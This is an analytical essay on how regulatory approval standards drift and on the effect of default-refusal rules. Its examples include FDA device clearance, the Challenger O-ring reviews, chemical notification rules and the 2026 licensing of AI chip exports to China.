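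Congress strengthened the FDA's powers at the end of 2022 in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report their progress about every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval if a company neglects the trial or the trial fails. Drugs whose confirmatory trials start early tend to get verdicts sooner, according to *Expediting treatments in the 21st century*. One reason may be that companies start sooner on the drugs they trust most, but a trial that is already running is also harder to delay.

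### Conditions that disappeared from export licences

A condition can also fail because the licensing agency drops it. In 2025 GAO reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security had sometimes removed conditions from export licences without consulting the departments that had recommended them. The Defense Department identified seven licences where it said the bureau had removed conditions agreed by an interagency committee after a dispute.

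The bureau acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven licences and said it had eventually imposed conditions on the other two. It said the removed conditions only repeated the exporter's assurances on three licences, and covered goods or uses outside the deal on two. It relied on its own 2014 memorandum about standard licence terms. Defense officials replied that leaders on both sides had agreed the memorandum did not let the bureau act alone.

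Seven licences are few among tens of thousands a year, and if the bureau's explanation is right, the removals may have done little harm. But Defense officials found them by chance while looking up precedents for new applications, so nobody outside the bureau knows how many others there were. The bureau said it had agreed in 2023 to send such disagreements to the interagency dispute process. GAO doubted this would be enough because the seven had already been through that process. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendation to consult other agencies first, but in December 2025 it said it planned no further response, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

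### What makes a condition real

A condition has to be specific enough for an inspector to tell whether the company has met it. An inspector can easily check some of CFIUS's terms, such as keeping certain equipment in the United States or separating computer networks, but could not check a promise to "take security seriously."

Someone also has to check that permit holders meet their conditions. The Corps expects permit holders to file 51,644 certificates a year stating that they have done so, each taking about ten minutes. The certificates help in deciding where to send inspectors but are weak evidence by themselves. In 1988 GAO found that Corps districts did not look systematically for violations and suspended or revoked few permits. For endangered species, GAO recommended in 2009 that the wildlife service build a database of the monitoring reports that consultations require, and Li was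 still asking for it eight years later.

The export bureau made 1,509 checks on foreign buyers and users in 2023, about one for every 25 applications it processed, and some of these came before it had granted a licence. CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025. It made 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024, when it also imposed five civil penalties, according to the law firm Wiley Rein. CFIUS also uses outside auditors and company reports, so it may still check a company's compliance in a year when it doesn't visit.

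The penalty matters as much as the inspection. In the wetland example, the developer earns $6 million if it keeps its promise and $10 million if it secretly builds the larger version. If the only penalty is a $500,000 fine, breaking the promise is more profitable even if the developer is certain to be caught. If the developer would instead lose its permit and the entire $10 million, breaking the promise is more profitable only when the chance of being caught is below 40%.

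Cancelling an approval works best when the holder still needs it. A drug company that loses approval can't go on selling the drug, and CFIUS can reopen a cleared deal after a material breach. A developer who has already filled a wetland loses less from cancellation, and an exporter whose goods have arrived may lose nothing. In those cases the reviewer should require the applicant to meet the most important conditions before the approval takes effect.

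## How one approval loosens the standard for the next

Once a reviewer has approved a project, with or without conditions, the next applicant can cite that approval. The reviewer may then start comparing new projects with the last one approved instead of with the stated threshold. If a project is only slightly riskier than the last, refusing it looks unfair or fussy, but approving it gives the next applicant a slightly riskier precedent to cite. A standard can drift this way even if the reviewer has plenty of time and no wish to please the industry.

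### Slippery slopes

The law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as any case in which one decision, which you might like, materially raises the chance that others will later make a second one, which you oppose. The first decision need not logically require the second. Volokh wrote mainly about voters, legislators and judges, though he said much of his analysis might also apply to administrative decisions. Some of his mechanisms seem to fit licensing well.

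One is the wish to treat similar applicants equally. Suppose a panel of nine considers product A and a somewhat riskier product B. (The example adapts one that Volokh gives for a court.)

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Approve both | Approve only A | Refuse both |
| 3 | Approve only A | Refuse both | Approve both |
| 2 | Refuse both | Approve both | Approve only A |

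If the panel had to approve both products or refuse both, it would refuse them by five votes to four. But if A arrives first, the panel approves it seven to two. When B arrives, the two members who most dislike unequal treatment vote for it, and it passes six to three. Nobody has changed their mind, yet the panel has approved both products, which five of its nine members think is worse than refusing both.

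People also tend to let small changes through because they save their limited time for big ones, and anyone who fights a small change risks looking like an extremist. Volokh suggests that judges look less closely at a case that resembles a cluster of earlier decisions than at one that differs greatly from them. A licensing officer with a hundred files would be sensible to do the same, which makes the habit hard to criticise in any single case.

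Each approval can also change what looks moderate. In an experiment that Volokh describes, half of the participants preferred a mid-level camera to a cheap one. When the experimenters added an expensive third camera, more than two and a half times as many people chose the mid-level camera as the cheap one. Similarly, the riskiest product on the market may look moderate once a riskier one is approved.

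### Clearing a medical device by comparison

In the United States, the legal test for most medical devices is comparison with an earlier product. The manufacturer files a submission, called a 510(k) after a section of the drug and device law, arguing that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one or more "predicates", which are devices already legally on the market with a similar intended use. If the new device uses different technology, the FDA can ask for the evidence it needs, including clinical studies, to decide whether the difference makes the device less safe or effective. If the FDA finds the devices equivalent, it "clears" the new one for sale.

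The cleared device can then serve as a predicate itself. Congress explicitly allowed this in 1990, according to *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), an Institute of Medicine review that the FDA requested. A device may therefore be cleared by comparison with a second device, which was cleared by comparison with a third, and so on back to products that were on sale when Congress began regulating devices in this way in 1976. Clearance means only that the new device is as safe and effective as its predicate, and nobody had systematically assessed the safety of the original devices.

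The FDA cleared 90% of the 13,199 submissions it evaluated for low- and medium-risk devices from 2003 to 2007, according to GAO figures quoted in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*. It seldom refused even devices with new technology. Of those it reached a decision on in fiscal years 2005 to 2007, it found 99.5% equivalent, although this figure excludes submissions that ended without a decision.

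The Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) process could not become a real test of safety while the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device, and it recommended replacing the process. It also said that it saw no public-health crisis and that doctors' long use of the original devices gave some confidence in them, but it criticized the FDA for collecting too little information after clearance for anyone to be sure either way.

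### A hip with 95 ancestors

The best-known failure of this system is the ASR, an artificial hip whose metal ball moved in a metal socket. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) traced its predicates, their predicates and so on, and found 95 different devices. Some ancestors of such hips had themselves failed, and manufacturers had recalled them or stopped selling them, but their original clearances still counted, according to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2013).

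According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the ancestry study concluded that the FDA had cleared the hip although nobody had ever shown that it was safe and effective. After nine months, Australia's national register of joint replacements showed that surgeons were having to replace the ASR unusually often. A clinical trial might have revealed this before the hip went on sale. Instead, the FDA told manufacturers of metal-on-metal hips to study patients who already had them, including their chromium and cobalt levels, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). In 2016 the agency began requiring direct evidence of safety and effectiveness for these hips.

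One failure among tens of thousands of devices doesn't show that the whole system has drifted. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 cleared devices that had the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 44.1% had relied on predicates with the same class of recall, and 48.1% later served as predicates for newer devices. ScienceBlog reported that devices based on recalled predicates were more than six times as likely to have such a recall as those with recall-free predicates.

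A new device may well inherit a dangerous design from its predicate. But the two are also usually the same kind of device, and some kinds are riskier than others. If pumps that deliver powerful drugs fail more dangerously than bandages, recalled pumps will tend to have recalled predicates even if each generation of pump is safer than the last.

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* shows how misleading recall rates can be. It compared devices cleared through the 510(k) route with devices that had gone through premarket approval, a stricter process for the riskiest devices in which the manufacturer must show safety and effectiveness directly. Within nine years, 12.6% of the 510(k) devices had a recall, compared with 32.0% of those with premarket approval. For the most serious recalls, the figures were 0.9% and 5.8%. The rates are presumably higher under premarket approval because the devices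 that go through it are more dangerous.

### Twenty small steps

Suppose a reviewer lets each new device be up to 5% riskier than its predicate, and every manufacturer uses the whole allowance. After 20 generations the risk is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, times what it was at the start, even though every device stayed within the limit.

A reviewer would struggle to notice any one of these steps. If the original device harms 1% of patients, the next generation harms 1.05%. A trial would need more than 600,000 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Comparing the original with the twentieth generation, which harms 2.65%, would take only about 1,000 patients in each group.

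The risk compounds only if new devices tend to be riskier than their predicates. If half were 5% safer and half were 5% riskier, the average risk would stay the same. Manufacturers often fix the faults of earlier models. They are more likely to use all the extra risk they are allowed when the riskier design is cheaper or easier to sell, and when patients and doctors can't see the difference.

A fixed reference point stops the compounding. Suppose no device may have more than 1.5 times the risk of the original. The eighth generation, at 1.48 times, passes, but the ninth, at 1.55 times, fails, even though it is only 5% riskier than a device already on the market. AI companies that judge a new model's risk relative to their rivals' models lack this protection unless they also set an absolute limit.

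But the reference has to be a good one. Comparing every device directly with the unassessed products of 1976 would have limited drift without showing that any of them were safe. An old reference can also become too lenient as technology improves, so someone has to tighten it periodically.

The FDA has moved slightly towards fixed references. Since 2019, manufacturers of some well-understood types of device have been able to show that a product meets published performance criteria instead of comparing its performance directly with a predicate's. In 2023 it also proposed guidance encouraging manufacturers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. But such guidance isn't binding, and Joseph Ross, a professor of medicine at Yale, said in the ScienceBlog report that ending the use of recalled predicates would require Congress to act. The Institute of Medicine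 recommended replacing the 510(k) process, but Congress has not done so. When the recommendation appeared, the National Law Review noted that nobody expected it to be adopted.

### The space shuttle's seals

Past success can also loosen a standard, as in the classic example of NASA's decisions to keep launching the space shuttle. Before each flight, NASA had to certify in a series of Flight Readiness Reviews that the shuttle was fit to fly. In January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board.

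Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint in the space shuttle's boosters. Neither NASA nor Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes what happened when gas reached them.

| Flight | What engineers found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring | The top-level review for the next flight did not discuss it |
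| February 1984 | Damage to primary rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that damage could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held in a laboratory test, so NASA accepted the risk |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed a primary ring, and heat had reached a backup ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had lost 0.032 inches | NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

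A member of the commission told Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, that as the damage increased, his criteria for flight "went up too". Mulloy agreed that this was true in the case where the primary ring had failed.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman objected to claiming a safety margin for a part that was already being damaged. NASA had claimed a safety factor of three because gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. Even though the bridge hasn't collapsed, it has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

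The space shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights was 79% (0.99²⁴). Even at a risk of 1 in 25, it would have been 38%.

The shuttle's record of damage was more informative than its record of safe returns. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The night before Challenger launched with its joints at about 31°F, managers looked only at the flights with damage, which hid the link between cold and damage.

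### Gambling or honest error

The commission thought NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time", and Feynman compared this to Russian roulette. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), arguing that the engineers and managers sincerely believed the shuttle was safe. In her account, they had repeatedly seen something go wrong without disaster and come to regard it as normal, a process she called the "normalization of deviance".

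Vaughan's *System Effects* explains how the evidence misled the shuttle booster engineers. After a flight with O-ring damage, the next flight often had little or none, so the engineers thought they had fixed the problem. They attributed the worst damage to freak conditions that were unlikely to recur. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed normal for the boosters. The Flight Readiness Reviews didn't correct this belief, because senior reviewers relied on analysis from the same project teams that had already accepted the damage.

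Vaughan's account explains the early years better than the last few months. By July 1985, some people at Thiokol were clearly no longer convinced that the joint was safe enough. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer there, was warning his superiors in writing that a failed joint could cause "loss of human life". Still, if most of those involved had honestly persuaded themselves, punishing recklessness would not have helped much. They needed someone outside the project to test their reasoning.

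Feynman found a similar decline in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. NASA seems to have begun by certifying an engine for only half the time that two sample engines had each run without failure. It later applied this rule to separate parts. After finding that turbine blades had cracked by 1,375 seconds of running (adjusted for power), NASA set the limit for blades at 1,375 seconds, which removed the twofold margin. Officials then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. A fixed rule therefore provides little protection if the people it restrains can redefine its terms.

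The shuttle's flight software had a better record. A separate group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error as serious, even though the error had harmed nobody. The group had found only about six errors. Feynman saw no sign of falling standards there, although managers had recently suggested cutting the tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the programme.

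### Telling learning from drift

Reviewers should sometimes become easier to satisfy. The shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first 125,000 seconds. Engineers had studied the failures and apparently fixed many of the causes, so NASA could reasonably trust the engines more without accepting any more risk.

Standards can also tighten, especially after a disaster, as American drug law did after thalidomide. After losing the shuttle Challenger, NASA reviewed its list of critical parts, began recording every anomaly, and brought more engineers and astronauts into the final reviews. But the safety offices at NASA's centres still got their money from the activities they oversaw, and Vaughan blames later decisions by the White House and Congress for undoing some of these changes. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after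 years of accepting that pieces of insulating foam would break off and hit the shuttle.

One could separate learning from drift by giving a new application to a competent reviewer who doesn't know what earlier reviewers decided. The reviewer would have the original threshold and all the safety evidence collected since, which must include damage and near misses as well as the number of safe outcomes. If the reviewer would approve the application, the change in the standard reflects learning. If they would approve it only after hearing that similar ones had passed, the standard has drifted. By this test, the shuttle launches after April 1985 look like drift, because the reviewer would have seen that an O-ring had eroded by almost twice the supposed maximum and that nobody fully understood how the joints sealed.

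One can also apply the test to an openly announced policy change, such as the US government's on AI chip exports, to see whether new evidence justified it.

A lack of reported harm is evidence of safety only if someone would have noticed the harm. Volokh suggests asking whether something else could explain a good result, whether the measurements miss some of the harms, and whether the people judging it are impartial. He also advises agreeing on how to evaluate a policy before adopting it, while its opponents still have some bargaining power. A regulator could likewise require a register of patients before clearing the first device of a new kind. With good records, it could later compare the newest device with the oldest and find out whether twenty generations of "equivalent" products had made patients safer or less safe.

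## What changes when refusal is the default

An earlier approval helps an applicant less if the rule tells the reviewer to refuse when in doubt. Critics of permissive gates therefore often ask for a presumption of denial. The default matters when the evidence is inconclusive or the reviewer never answers, and it also affects which applications companies file. It makes no difference in clear cases, because a competent reviewer will approve a plainly safe product and refuse a plainly dangerous one under either rule.

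### How small a risk is small enough

Suppose a developer wants to release an AI model, and *p* is the chance that the release would do serious harm. A safe release brings a benefit *B*, an unsafe one causes a loss *H*, and a refusal brings neither. The expected value of approving is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*, which is positive when

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If the loss is 50 times the benefit, the reviewer should approve only when the chance of harm is below 1/51, or 1.96%. If the loss is 100 times the benefit, the limit is 1/101, or 0.99%.

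Now suppose that 5% of models are unsafe, and that a test catches 80% of the unsafe ones but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. For 1,000 models, the results would be as follows.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Chance that a model in this group is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Models that pass | 10 | 855 | 1.16% |
| Models that the test flags | 40 | 95 | 29.6% |

Without the test, the reviewer should refuse every model, because 5% is above both limits. A pass lowers the chance of harm to 1.16%, so the reviewer should approve if the loss is 50 times the benefit and refuse if it is 100 times. Approving all 865 models that pass would bring a net gain of 355*B* in the first case and a net loss of 145*B* in the second. The test results are the same in both cases, so the right decision depends on the size of the harm, which nobody can estimate to within a factor of two for a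 future AI model.

A refusal after one test need not be final, because the developer can pay for a second. If the second test is as good as the first and its errors are independent, a model that passes both has only a 0.26% chance of being unsafe, well below either limit. But if the second test misses the same unsafe models as the first, it doesn't help the reviewer identify them.

### When nobody can work out the number

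Reviewers seldom know *p* to two decimal places. A reviewer might know only that it lies between 0.5% and 3%, while the limit is 1.96%. Under a presumption of denial, the reviewer refuses until the applicant shows that the whole range lies below the limit, but if the government has to prove danger, the reviewer approves until someone shows that it all lies above.

The default also determines who has a reason to reduce uncertainty. When doubt leads to refusal, the applicant will pay for more tests as long as they cost less than the approval is worth. If doubt leads to approval instead, the applicant does better by leaving awkward questions unanswered, and the government has to find the money and access to answer them. This is probably the best argument for refusing by default where the applicant controls the evidence, although it doesn't solve the problem of selective testing.

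### The value of waiting

Sometimes the reviewer's best answer is "not yet". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that when a decision can't be undone and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own.

For a model that has passed the first test, with a possible loss of 50 times the benefit, approving now is worth 0.41*B* on average, so it is better than refusing for good. But if waiting six months would lose a tenth of the benefit and reveal for certain whether the model is unsafe, waiting is worth 0.89*B*, more than twice as much. Waiting would still be better if the delay lost half the benefit.

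Waiting has less of an advantage if the developer can undo the release. If the developer offers the model only through its own servers, and can switch it off in time to prevent four-fifths of the harm, the loss falls to 10*B*. Approving now is then worth 0.87*B*, almost as much as waiting. A developer that has published the weights cannot switch the model off.

This argument justifies a temporary refusal only if someone uses the time to learn something. If the application sits in a queue for six months, the reviewer is as uncertain as before and there is less benefit left to gain. Some refusals also can't be undone. A patient may die before a drug is approved, and a small company may run out of money.

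### New chemicals after silence stopped meaning yes

In 2016, the United States stopped allowing companies to make new industrial chemicals simply because the regulator had not acted in time. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. If the agency did not extend the review, ask for tests or impose restrictions in time, the company could start production.

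The law did not require companies to test a chemical before notifying the EPA, and GAO reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices contained any health or safety test data. For the rest, EPA scientists largely had to predict a chemical's effects from its structure and from similar substances. To order tests, the agency generally first had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people would be exposed to it. A company could therefore be better off knowing little about its product than testing it and finding problems.

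By 2005 companies had submitted about 32,000 new chemicals, and the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of roughly 3,500 of them, or 11%. The agency has since said that, before 2016, it made formal safety decisions on only about a fifth of the notices it received. The others went ahead by default, though many had in effect been approved informally, because staff screened the notices and set aside without further review those that seemed to be of low concern.

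In June 2016 Congress required the EPA to reach a finding on every new chemical. A company can now start production if the agency finds that the chemical is "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk. If the agency has too little information to judge, it must issue an order that restricts or prohibits the chemical until it knows more. If the agency misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait.

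By early 2017, the new default had produced a queue of more than 600 chemicals. The EPA said that August that it had cleared the backlog, but delays continued. GAO found in 2023 that the EPA typically completed fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days, and partly blamed poor workforce planning. The EPA also restricted a much larger share of new chemicals than the 11% in GAO's earlier figures. Some of this increase was automatic, because the EPA now issues an order when information is missing, whereas it previously took no action.

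Chemical companies saw the restrictions and delays as a sign that the law was failing. They complained that the EPA was restricting uses nobody planned, and that slow reviews were keeping products safer than the ones they would replace off the market. The second complaint is hard to dismiss, because about 60,000 chemicals were already in use when the old law took effect and never had to pass this gate. Refusing a new solvent may therefore leave people exposed to an old one. In the break-even formula, the harm that the new product would prevent belongs in *B*, which raises the limit.

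Environmental groups replied that reviews had been fast under the old law because the agency mostly did not have to decide anything, and that Congress had asked for more restrictions. They are right about the law's purpose, but the restriction rate can't show whether the public became safer. To find out, we would need to know how many of the chemicals that went through unrestricted before 2016 turned out to be harmful, and whether the new reviews would have caught them.

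Changing the default also did not keep the standard of proof constant. From about 2018 the EPA cleared more chemicals without orders, by judging each company's intended use and leaving other foreseeable uses to separate rules. It abandoned this approach in March 2021, under a new president, although the statute had not changed. Several EPA scientists complained in 2021 that managers, under pressure to get through the backlog, had pushed them to play down hazards. When refusal is the default, a chemical can't get through just because nobody looked at it, but officials can still become easier to convince.

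### Chips for China

With AI chips, the government moved the default in the other direction. On 15 January 2026 it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips to China and Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets limits on a chip's processing performance and memory bandwidth, and chips above those limits still face the presumption of denial.

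To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale won't delay any American customer's order and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely. An American laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must test a sample before export. If the exporter neither supplies the certifications nor commits to supplying them before export, officials review the application under the old presumption of denial, which now works partly as a penalty for withholding evidence.

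The presumption of denial also still applies to Chinese-owned buyers in other countries. Such a company could have its application for a data centre in Shanghai reviewed case by case but face the presumption for one in Singapore.

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected to receive 100 more applications a year as a result, because companies are more likely to apply under case-by-case review. Officials rarely acknowledge so directly that a refusal default discourages applications. The figure of 100 is a rough paperwork estimate. The bureau allowed 28.3 hours for all 100 applications, or 17 minutes each, although it puts the basic form alone at about half an hour. The extra applications could lower the approval rate even though the rule became more generous.

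President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and the revised licensing rule followed five weeks later. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, argued that export controls should evolve with technology and that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Although the H200 is no longer Nvidia's newest chip, Chinese alternatives still could not match it in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Neither the rule nor the announcement offers new evidence that such chips had become less useful to China's military. The government seems mainly to have put a higher value on the benefit of selling, which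 makes this an open change of policy rather than a case of learning or drift.

### One chip in four

On 19 November 2026 Congress published an unusually detailed set of licensing records. Companies had asked to export 3.4 million of these chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the bureau had approved more than 879,000, or about 26%, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

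People read this figure in opposite ways. In Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), the financial analyst Stacy Rasgon took "about one out of every four" as a sign that officials were not approving everything. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, thought the bureau had approved licences "with little scrutiny".

The percentage can't settle this, because it is a share of the chips requested, and companies choose how many to request. Nvidia applied in December 2025 to send 445,000 H200s to the internet company Tencent, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), a machine-written news report. The bureau approved 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries. An exporter that expects officials to cut its request has good reason to ask for more than it needs. The rule's cap, at half of American shipments, may also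 have limited the total, however carefully officials examined the buyers. The other 2.6 million chips were not necessarily refused, since officials may have reduced some requests, returned others or left them pending. However, Kessler told Congress in July that the bureau had denied some applications for failing to meet the requirements, as Financial News' *U.S. Commerce Department Says Only Tiny Number of NVIDIA H200 Chips* (2026) reports.

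The approved buyers are more worrying than the total. Four of them, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) that this cast doubt on whether there had been any serious security review. He spoke of chips "sent to China", but the records show approvals, not shipments. The Pentagon also listed some buyers only after the bureau had approved their licences.

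According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD told officials in all their applications that the chance of the chips being diverted was "low". Yet some of Nvidia's applications named two firms that Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, described as suspected smuggling fronts. It is unclear whether the bureau approved sales involving them. If every applicant gives itself the same rating, reviewers can't use it to tell good applications from bad ones and have to investigate the buyers independently. Nvidia replied that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

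### Why so few chips arrived

A licence permits a shipment but does not guarantee one. In February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy them, but none had received any. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong by mid-July.

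American rules explain some of the early delay. Exporters had to collect the certifications and arrange the testing. The government also wanted 25% of the revenue. Because American law bars it from charging a fee on exports, it required the chips to pass through the United States, where it could collect the money as an import tariff. This requirement contributed to China's objections, because Chinese officials worried that someone might tamper with the chips while they were in the United States, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026).

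From the summer, Chinese policy seems to have been the main constraint. Beijing wants its companies to depend less on American technology, and it began deciding import requests case by case. Moon (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s each (*China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*). Both companies had American licences for H200s but had to keep most of the licensed chips outside the mainland, according to James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, two unnamed people told Reuters in a report carried by AsiaOne.

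That stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report. Based on the price of an eight-chip server a year earlier, an H200 costs very roughly $35,000, so $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stockpile as sold, or the sources' figure is too high.

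In mid-November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason.

We can infer very little about how strict the American review was from the small number of deliveries, because China's gate came after America's and was harder to pass. If Beijing relented and Nvidia resumed shipping, the companies could use their existing licences without an American reviewer deciding again whether the sales were wise.

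Buyers also looked for ways to avoid needing a licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Other Chinese companies rented Nvidia computing power in third countries, until the Commerce Department issued a rule against it on 16 November. A strict default can only affect transactions that need a licence, and a stricter one gives buyers more reason to find transactions that don't.

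### Objections to presuming denial

A presumption of denial gives up benefits that nobody will measure, because the people who would have benefited never apply. In a 2023 review of the bureau, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee argued that the loss would be small in China's case. Licensed exports of controlled goods to China were worth $1.5 billion in 2021, about 1% of all American exports to the country, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). The argument is fair for 2021 but does not carry over to AI chips, because Nvidia's licensed sales to China in a single quarter of 2026 exceeded the 2021 total for all controlled goods.

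Still, revenue overstates the benefit to the country. McGuire argues that every chip Nvidia sells to China is one that an American company can't buy. The January rule is meant to prevent this by requiring exporters to certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders. If the certification is accurate, his objection is much weaker, but the exporter provides the supporting data.

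Opponents also warn that a strict default invites political exceptions. When almost everyone is refused, an exemption is very valuable, and companies that want one will lobby the people who can change the rule. The H200 decision fits this description. President Trump removed the presumption of refusal himself, so licensing officers didn't have to bend it. According to Ya Libnan, the decision followed a meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive at the time.

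The 25% cut makes this worse because the government, which employs the reviewers, earns money from it only when they approve a license. If the cut applied to all of Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter, the government took in about $600 million. Drug companies also pay the FDA for reviews, but they owe the application fee whether or not the agency approves the drug.

The companies that already benefit can also capture the exception process. The January rule covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when the government published it, which helps Nvidia and AMD and shuts out any newcomer. The restriction also has an innocent explanation, since it stops companies from designing new chips for the Chinese market that fall just under the limits, as Nvidia and AMD did under earlier controls. The text of the rule fits both explanations, so by itself it is weak evidence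 of capture.

These objections are serious, but most also apply to case-by-case review, where companies can lobby over each application in private. An advantage of a presumption of denial is that officials usually have to act publicly to loosen controls substantially. The January rule was published, so critics could attack it the same week. If officials had kept the presumption and quietly approved 879,000 chips as exceptions, outsiders might have learned of it only from the records that Congress released ten months later.

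### Defining the presumption

In the 2023 House review, Michael McCaul proposed making the presumption much stricter. He complained that nobody had defined the term, so the four departments that review export applications each applied their own standard and Congress could not hold the bureau to account. He wanted "presumption of denial" to mean that officials would refuse a licence "in essentially every instance", whatever the item, according to Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*. He wanted Congress to write this into law if the bureau would not put it into its regulations. He also proposed applying the presumption to all goods under the export rules for every company on the Entity List, which would have ended the special policies for Huawei and SMIC.

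A strict definition of default refusal would make auditing easy, since any approval would stand out and someone would have to explain it. In *House 90-Day Review Report*, trade lawyers McClafferty and Mince (2023) expected such a definition to make deals with listed Chinese companies much harder, if not impossible.

But a gate that refuses in essentially every instance is effectively a ban, and it would refuse harmless applications along with dangerous ones. It would have covered the components for treating tumours at Sichuan University's hospital. Companies would also stop applying, so the bureau would lose a source of information about who wants to buy what. The word "essentially" still leaves room for undefined exceptions, and the rule needs to specify what an applicant would have to prove to get one.

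Defining the presumption in the regulations would not have prevented the change of January 2026 either. The bureau rewrote its own rule, which took effect on the day of publication. It did not have to ask for public comment first, because Congress has exempted export controls from the usual procedure. The bureau could rewrite a definition in the same way. Only a statute could be harder to undo, depending on its exceptions. One House bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), would have written the presumption into law for companies on the Entity List, but with an exception clause.

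McCaul's latest bill, which he introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2026, is milder. It would give the government 90 days to publish the standards and factors that licensing officers should consider under a presumption of denial. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 1, according to *Cramer, Kim Introduce Legislation to Ensure American Export Security* (Office of Senator Kevin Cramer). By June it was waiting for a vote in the full House, according to *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (O'Kane, 2026).

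This version might do more to limit drift than the original proposal, even though it does not specify how often officials should refuse. Its effect depends on the standards the bureau publishes. If they state what an applicant must prove and how certain the reviewer must be, an auditor could check whether an approved file met them. But almost any approval would comply with standards that only list topics for officers to "consider", such as the buyer's reputation and the sensitivity of the goods.

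## Government review of frontier AI models in 2026

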